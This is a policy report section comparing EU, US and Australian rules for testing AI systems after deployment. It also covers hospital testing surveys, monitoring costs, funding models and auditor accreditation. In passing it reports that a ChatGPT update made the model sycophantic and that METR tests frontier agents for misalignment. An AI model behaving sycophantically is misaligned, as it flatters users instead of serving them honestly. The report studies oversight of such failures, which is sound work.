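| Assessment of effects on rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems that public authorities already had | Developers and deployers | By 2 August 2030 |

The developers' duties in Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the omnibus didn't postpone them. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. On a literal reading, a developer could argue that no system yet meets the definition. A regulator might disagree, but would find that hard to argue before December 2027.

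Many systems will be exempt from the duties for much longer. The Act will apply to "operators" of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the new rules begin. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption will cover both the developer of an old hiring tool and an employer that runs it. The preamble to the omnibus extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If a hiring tool first went on sale in 2026, a company could therefore buy a copy in 2030, and neither the developer nor the buyer would have these duties. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that work well, but it also gives developers a reason to delay major improvements.

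Public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the system's design has changed. If the benefits office installed its software in 2025 and the developer never changed it significantly, the office could wait until then.

Deployers currently have only a mild training duty. Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require them to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stronger requirement for competent overseers is in Article 26, which does not apply yet.

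The official guidance is also incomplete. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission released its draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Guidance on the developer's monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin. It will include a template, which will be voluntary because the omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard form. The omnibus also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 but sets no date.

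### What US federal agencies must do

US federal agencies already have testing duties under memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into structures and procedures that officials can follow.

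The main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition, federal hiring and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who decides that one of these uses doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. By contrast, an employer in New York can decide, without telling anyone, that the hiring law doesn't cover its software.

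Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. An agency that can't examine the model or its code must still test the system, either by sending it queries and observing the answers or by giving test data to the vendor and getting the results back. The second method is riskier because the vendor could train its system on the test data. The memorandum encourages agencies to check whether a vendor has done this. An agency could also hold back half of its test cases and run them itself.

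The agency must then write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process, describes the data, considers effects on privacy and civil rights, summarises the costs and sets a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer within the agency looks for gaps, and their comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

The memorandum calls this reviewer independent but requires only that the person "has not been involved in the development" of the system. When an agency buys finished software, nearly everyone at the agency meets that condition, including the manager who chose the product. New York's rules also disqualify anyone who has helped to use the tool. The signature is still useful because it shows who knew about the reviewer's concerns and went ahead.

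Once the system is in use, the agency must keep testing it, with periodic human review "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, the data and the context. The agency must also assess the system's operators and train them regularly on that particular system. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

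These rules would give a federal office a better chance of finding the fault in the benefits software. A test before launch would have missed it, because a later update introduced it. If the office had a reviewer check 500 of a month's 2,000 recommendations, chosen at random, about 10 would be wrongful refusals of disabled applicants with arrears. The reviewer would see them all together, while a caseworker would take five months to encounter as many.

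### Exceptions and evidence of compliance

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Small pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices, though agencies should follow those practices where practicable. The memorandum describes these pilots as "of limited scale and duration" but gives no figures, so an agency could run one for a long time. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

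Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices. They must safely stop using any system that doesn't meet them. Agencies provide most of the evidence of their own compliance. Most must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, an inventory of their AI uses every year, and a summary of each waiver or a statement that they have none.

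These documents can show which exceptions an agency admits to, but they are weak evidence that it tested its systems well. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish their test results or impact assessments. An agency with no waivers may have met every requirement, or may have failed to recognise some of its systems as high-impact. The budget office can ask for the records, but it is also responsible for speeding up agencies' use of AI. The memorandum provides for no outside inspection and gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

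M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so a private hospital that uses a sepsis alert has no duty under the memorandum to test it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no general requirement for operators to monitor their AI systems against the conditions of approval, and no standard, mandatory channel for reporting failures.

### Australia's rule on periodic testing

Under *Statement 38* of Australia's technical standard for government AI, agencies "must" test a system periodically after deployment and have a clear framework for managing any problems. They must also monitor performance and drift against predefined measures. The testing requirement is more direct than the EU rules, which a deployer can satisfy by monitoring alone.

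The standard also describes how to find problems that an accuracy score would miss. It suggests observing staff while they use the system, because interviews and observation may reveal more than a survey. It also recommends looking for missing data, for example by checking whether some groups aren't using the system at all. The benefits office might learn this way that disabled people had stopped applying. But the statement doesn't set a testing interval or a pass mark, or require the tester to be independent of the team that runs the system.

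### Testing, independence and money

The table compares what the three sets of rules require of an operator once a high-risk or high-impact system is in use. The duties in the EU column have not yet taken effect.

| | EU deployers | US federal agencies | Australian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Not required, though they may test for bias | Required, with periodic human review where feasible | Required periodically |
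| Monitoring | According to the developer's instructions | For harm and for changes in the system or its context | Against measures defined in advance |
| Independence | No independent reviewer | A reviewer inside the agency for the impact assessment | No independent tester in Statement 38 |
| Money | "Necessary support" for the people who oversee the system | "Appropriate resources", without a set amount | Agencies must monitor costs, but get no testing budget |

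The American and Australian rules require more of operators, but the AI Act does more to make them share information outside their organisation. A US agency can find a serious fault, correct it and never tell other agencies that use the same product. An EU deployer will have to tell both the developer and the regulator. Ideally, a law would require both testing and reporting, because a duty to report is of little use if nobody looks for faults, and a test result that isn't shared helps only the office that ran the test.

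None of these rules sets aside money for an operator's tests. Under the omnibus, the AI Office now supervises applications whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Unlike METR, it can inspect the company's premises, appoint independent outside experts and order the company to give it access to the system. If it finds a violation, it can recover all its costs from the company. However, it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, not to study every risk that might interest an evaluator.

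The city benefits office has no comparable powers. Article 26 gives it no right to examine the software it runs, and the reviewer who checks 500 recommendations would have to be paid from the same budget as its caseworkers.

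## How the two roles can be defined, staffed and paid for

A benefits office that has to fund tests from its caseworkers' budget will probably do little testing. Testers in the other cases had different funding and different limits on what they could see and do.

| Case | Who tested | Who paid | Access | What they tested | Who could publish | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
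| Sepsis alerts | Mostly researchers at hospitals that use them | Mostly the hospitals, as employers | Patient records and the model's scores | Accuracy, timing, differences between groups | The researchers | The hospital |
| Police facial recognition | The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and Cambridge researchers | The police and the government | The software, with live cameras or recorded footage | Correct and false alerts by group | Mainly the bodies that commissioned the tests | The police |
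| Company applications in Singapore | Specialist testing firms | Companies and testers both contributed staff time | From documents and expert staff to final answers only | Inaccuracy, offensive content, hostile prompts | The company decided what to reveal | The company |
| ChatGPT update | OpenAI's staff and expert testers, then users | OpenAI; users were unpaid | The new model; users saw only its replies | Usefulness, safety and preferences, but not sycophancy | OpenAI, and users for their own complaints | OpenAI |
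| Driverless car crashes | Waymo and IIHS | Waymo; motor insurers | Waymo's own records; crash reports and Waymo's mileage for IIHS | Crash rates | Each for its own study | Waymo or a regulator |
| Stopped school buses | Austin's school district | The district | Cameras on its own buses | Whether cars obeyed the stop signals | The district | Waymo or a regulator |
| Frontier AI agents | Mainly METR | Donors | Whatever the company allowed | Misalignment and the speed of AI research | METR, after the company's redactions | The company |
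| New York hiring tools | An auditor chosen by the employer or vendor | Normally the employer or vendor | Applicants' data or test data | Selection rates by sex and race | The employer, which must publish a summary | The employer |
| US agencies' high-impact AI | The agency | The agency | The model, or only its answers | Results expected in real use | The agency, with no duty to publish | The agency |

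None of the outside testers could stop the systems they had tested. The testers at hospitals, OpenAI and the federal agencies worked for organisations that could stop the systems, but those organisations also wanted to use them.

Funding explains less about a tester's independence than one might expect. METR takes no money from AI companies for its assessments, yet Anthropic removed from one assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Michigan's researchers worked for a hospital system that used Epic's model, and they published results that embarrassed Epic, but their employer had little to lose from that. A study of how slowly the hospital's own staff responded to alerts would have been a harder test of their independence.

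### Whether operators can be independent testers

One view is that operators should never count as independent, because they would be judging their own choices. The opposing view is that nobody else sees the system in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight published in 2026, supports the second view. Its warning signs for a hospital include clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the software, requests for IT help, near misses and changes in how long staff take to process the output. An outsider would get all of this information from the hospital.

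Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, try to solve both problems by having an outsider interview everyone involved, from managers to end users and the people affected, and compare the answers with a chart of who should have done what. They tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The method uncovered problems specific to each system, though the researchers were testing their own work. They also define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the parcel company's internal auditors could qualify.

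In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, suggest a different division of labour. Developers would track drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt a product would check whether people use it safely. This matches what each side knows, but it relies on the developer to report when its own product gets worse.

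The two views about operators conflict less if one separates the steps of a test: recording what happened, choosing which cases to check, deciding what the right answers were, and acting on the result. Only the operator can do the recording. Its interests matter most when it chooses the cases and marks the answers, so an outside evaluator should draw the sample and re-mark part of it. The operator can then decide what to do, as long as the evaluator can publish the result whatever the operator decides.

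### What a role definition has to settle

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, identifies recurring requirements for organisations that use AI in medicine. These organisations should name who is accountable, decide in advance what to monitor and how often, and set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a system. The review offers these requirements as propositions, not a validated checklist. The table shows one way the parcel company could apply them.

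| | The company's own tester | The outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Record answers and corrections, check a sample every month | Draw the sample, re-mark part of it, report separately |
| Competence | Knows the refund rules and how customers write | Knows sampling and how chatbots fail |
| Access | All conversations, refunds and repeat complaints | The same records, without the company selecting them |
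| Reporting line | A director who did not choose the chatbot | The board, and the public once a year |
| Authority to pause | Can send refund questions to staff for two days | Can demand a written decision within two days |
| Protection | Written reasons and an outside review before any dismissal | A fixed term that the company can't cut short over a bad result |
| New test | Every quarter, and after an update, a serious complaint or a sudden change | Whenever its marks and the company's differ too much |

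Testers need access to outcomes as well as conversations, and outcomes can take time to arrive. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, estimates that for Epic's sepsis model, transfers to intensive care are known within hours or days, but diagnoses of sepsis typically take days or weeks. In the meantime, a tester can track missing data, changes in the number of alerts and how quickly staff respond.

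An update is probably the most important trigger for retesting. ChatGPT became sycophantic after an update, and Waymo cars passed school buses after another. An operator can't retest after a change it doesn't know about, so its contract should require the developer to announce every update in advance.

The authority to pause the system is useful only if people can do the work without it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a paper on health care, recommends that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI to stay proficient. The parcel company could have staff answer refund questions without the system for one day a month, which would also show how many people it needs during a pause. The paper also recommends naming someone to find the cause when performance declines. Otherwise, nobody may be responsible for investigating a decline that the tester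 reports.

Protection from retaliation should cover testers who pause the system in good faith and turn out to be wrong, as well as disputes over confidentiality like the one at OpenAI. Testers who fear punishment for a false alarm will wait until they are certain before they pause the system.

### What NIST heard about responsibility and resources

Specialists have not agreed on who should do this work. Rao and colleagues record several open questions from the workshops behind NIST's report on monitoring: who is responsible for monitoring, who should fix a fault, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Workshop participants also pointed out that outside evaluations often happen only once, and asked how to build something lasting.

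Several participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, especially if people must review the output or the system is an agent that performs long tasks. They also had difficulty hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. If its staff lack the expertise to notice faults, it might take a lack of recorded faults as a sign that the system is working well.

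Incentives were another obstacle. Customers have little reason to pay extra for monitoring unless they already want it, and companies have little reason to report incidents. Administrative burden can also discourage organisations that want to study their systems. One participant complained that even research exempt from full human-subjects review could take months to approve.

NIST held the three workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250 participants. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are only nearly verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme. The 87 papers came from searches, participants' suggestions and the references in other papers.

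This method is good for identifying obstacles, but it can't show how common they are, and the section on costs gives no amounts. The organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops. At the largest, about 84 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, although people could choose more than one role. Operators' experience may therefore be underrepresented.

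### How many hospitals test their models

Surveys of US hospitals provide better evidence of how many operators test. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of these hospitals, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had tested for bias. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias.

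Fewer hospitals had tested all or most of their models, and the share depended heavily on whether the hospital belonged to a larger group.

| Tested all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring or evaluation after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals with predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
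| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |

The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But among independent hospitals, the share testing for accuracy was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, while among hospitals in larger systems it rose from 66% to 76%.

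The gap between independent hospitals and the rest is much wider than the gap between small and large ones, which suggests that a small hospital can manage the work if it shares specialists with others. Healthcare Dive reported that in the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally. Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to do so, probably because building and testing require similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

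The wording of the survey may exaggerate the advantage of belonging to a system. A test counted if it used data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if head office had tested the model on patients elsewhere. Those results may not apply locally. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, an Epic model that predicts death had an AUROC of 0.82 among older adults at one health system, but 0.73 among Stanford patients with advanced cancer. The survey also relied on one knowledgeable person at each hospital, received responses from about half of the hospitals, and included no questions about how thorough the tests were.

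In 74% of the hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter of the hospitals named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence in banking, which is generous because those lines have different jobs. A committee, a department head and a senior executive who are all accountable for the same test may each assume that another is doing it.

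These are the newest national figures on testing, but hospitals' use of AI has changed quickly since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% the year before. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. The study did not report how many hospitals test these tools, whose output is harder to score than a risk prediction.

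### What the checking costs

The best-documented figure for staff time comes from Stanford. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models that identify patients who may die within about a year, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them. The audit took 115 person-hours, about three weeks of full-time work, spread over eight to ten months. The clinicians surveyed most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as obstacles to routine audits.

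To save time, the researchers asked doctors whether a patient's death within one or two years would surprise them, rather than waiting to see who died. On hospital medicine wards, Epic's model flagged only 20% of the patients whose doctors would not have been surprised, compared with 69% for Stanford's own model. That is valuable information for so little work, but doctors' expectations are an uncertain substitute for deaths. Across earlier studies, doctors had expected anywhere from 12% to 93% of the deaths that occurred within a year. The researchers also calculated that they needed only 19 to 176 patients per setting, enough to check overall calibration but not to compare small groups.

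Monitoring is a recurring cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes how the health system UW Health used dashboards and weekly reviews by people from several disciplines. If five people spent an hour a week in such a meeting, that would take 260 staff hours a year, not counting time spent checking cases. The paper warns that treating this work as general IT overhead hides whether existing staff have time for it.

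An invented budget for the parcel company shows how quickly the hours grow. The company believes that about 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and wants to know the rate to within 0.5 percentage points. Rearranging the usual formula for the margin of error, m, gives the number of answers to check:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² = 3.8416 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

To get the same precision for each of five groups of customers, it needs five times as many.

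| Invented budget | Answers to check | Hours at five minutes each | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, within 0.5 points | 3,012 | 251 | $10,040 |
| Five groups, each within 0.5 points | 15,060 | 1,255 | $50,200 |
| Five groups, each within 1 point | 3,765 | 314 | $12,550 |
| Outsider re-marks answers that staff passed | 600 | 50 | $2,000 |

The 1,255 hours would occupy one person for about 31 weeks. They don't include the time needed to design the test, have a second person mark each answer, or repeat the test every quarter. Accepting a margin of error of one point instead of half a point cuts the work by three quarters, so the company should first ask whether the extra precision would change any decision.

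The measure in the last row costs the least and adds the most independence. Suppose an outsider re-marks 600 randomly chosen answers that the company's staff had passed and finds no mistakes. The rule used for fatal crashes implies that staff probably missed errors in fewer than 0.5% of the answers they passed. If they reported an error rate of 2%, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 2.5%, before allowing for the ordinary margin of error.

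Money can't speed up the collection of answers for small groups. At 30 questions a month in Spanish, collecting 3,012 answers would take more than eight years, and the chatbot would have changed many times by then.

Operators can reduce the cost by checking extra answers only when something seems to have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and declines in performance, using methods that need few known correct answers for comparison. The parcel company could compare this month's questions with last month's automatically, and pay people to mark extra answers if the questions had changed. It would still need a small regular sample, because an update can make the answers worse while the questions stay the same. The paper also cites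 a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

For AI-written medical notes, *A prebill control plane for record integrity* suggests that a clinician or records specialist periodically mark each factual statement in a sample as supported, unsupported or impossible to determine. An error rate above a preset limit would trigger a review, narrower use or a pause. The proposed rate excludes undetermined statements, so if 940 of 1,000 statements are supported, 20 unsupported and 40 undetermined, the reported rate is 2.1%. If half of the undetermined statements were wrong, the actual rate would be 4%. The proposal sensibly reports undetermined statements separately, and an operator should set a limit for those too.

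### Who should pay

It makes sense for operators to pay for routine checks, since they choose to use the system and know which faults matter. But many AI tools don't bring in money to cover the cost. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) gives the example of software that writes medical notes. A hospital pays a fee per user for it but gets no new revenue. Testing adds to that cost. In a 2025 survey reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, only half of the health systems' finance chiefs surveyed said they had enough resources to implement AI tools at all.

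A developer can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, but if it also chooses the tester, it can choose a lenient one. A levy would let the developer pay without making that choice. Suppose the parcel company's chatbot has 200 business customers, and the developer pays $500 a year for each into a fund that an independent body manages. At $40 an hour, the $100,000 would buy 2,500 hours, enough to check 150 answers per customer. For a customer with a 2% error rate, the margin of error would be 2.2 percentage points, so the check could detect only a serious failure. Together, the 30,000 answers would measure the average error rate to within 0.16 points, and could include enough answers to Spanish speakers to measure the error rate for them as well. The developer would probably pass the cost on to its customers, and the body managing the fund would need protection from the companies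 that paid into it.

Pooling the results would require a shared registry where operators record results and incidents using the same definitions. This could help the cities whose benefits offices each see only their own 40 wrongful refusals. An office could not use the registry to judge whether its error rate was normal for its own applicants, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that separately held data, along with privacy and technical obstacles, limit monitoring across organisations. Operators might also hide faults if the registry identified them as the source, so it could name products publicly but disclose operators' names only to the regulator.

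Public laboratories can afford equipment and specialists that most operators can't. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) argue in *CIRCLE* that long-term study of people using AI may be beyond many teams working alone, and that such teams need shared methods and support. The NPL tested two facial recognition products on the same footage, which no single police force would have had much reason to do. But a public laboratory may depend on the government department that uses the system. The NPL's findings on the police database took about 15 months to reach the public. A laboratory with a fixed grant and a right to publish after, say, 60 days would be better protected.

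Small operators may need specialists more than equipment. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 hospital data, pointed to a possible model in the regional centres that the US government set up to help medical facilities adopt electronic records. Such centres could give independent hospitals the shared specialists that hospitals in larger systems already have.

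Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate test results, because they pay when a system causes harm. Motor insurers fund IIHS, which produced the best outside check on Waymo. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the technology trade association techUK, says insurers are also beginning to consider companies' testing practices when deciding on cover. However, insurers care about harm that leads to claims. A crash usually results in one, but an applicant who never learns that software rejected them won't make a claim. Insurance therefore suits physical damage better than discrimination or loss of privacy.

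For most operators, a mixture of funding seems best: their own money for monthly checks, a levy on developers for the outside re-marking, and public money for methods and for harms that nobody insures. The levy is the hardest part to introduce without a law, because a developer that volunteered to pay would have higher costs than its competitors.

### Auditors, their clients and accreditation

Auditors could become less dependent on repeat business if a fund like the one above assigned them. Where clients still choose their auditors, fixed terms would help, and so would registering each audit before anyone knows the result. Auditors could also disclose what share of their income comes from each client.

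The UK government has concentrated on auditors' quality. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, its technology department, DSIT, considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods or accrediting their firms. The government decided to begin with individuals and treat the other two as longer-term goals, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. That order is reasonable, since nobody can certify a method before the profession agrees on one. But certifying auditors doesn't change the fact that they work for firms that need clients.

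According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a consortium launched in June 2026 is developing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a guide to the information auditors need. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. techUK's *One year on* describes all three as still in progress a year after the roadmap. The guide may be the most useful, because even a highly qualified auditor can't find a fault in records that the client withholds. Since the code is voluntary, a client who dislikes its demands can hire an auditor who hasn't signed it.

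BCS says this industry added £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024, and cites a government estimate that the figure could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the adoption of AI fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year. The industry could also reach that figure by selling many cheap, lenient audits, so market size is a poor measure of the plan's success. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund that the government has also set up for new ways of testing AI.

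Accreditation is further along for firms that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing a scheme for these firms. The standard covers an organisation's management system, so a parcel company with clear responsibilities and regular reviews could hold a valid certificate while its chatbot gave wrong answers about refunds. Customers might easily mistake the certificate for a test of the chatbot, much as "audited" can describe very different levels of assurance for frontier models.

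An accreditation body could test auditors' skill by giving them a chatbot with known faults and counting how many they find. But an auditor who finds a fault in a real client's system may still leave it out of the report. To detect such omissions, the accreditation body would have to compare a random sample of published reports with the auditors' working notes. It would also have to withdraw accreditation from auditors who had left out serious findings.
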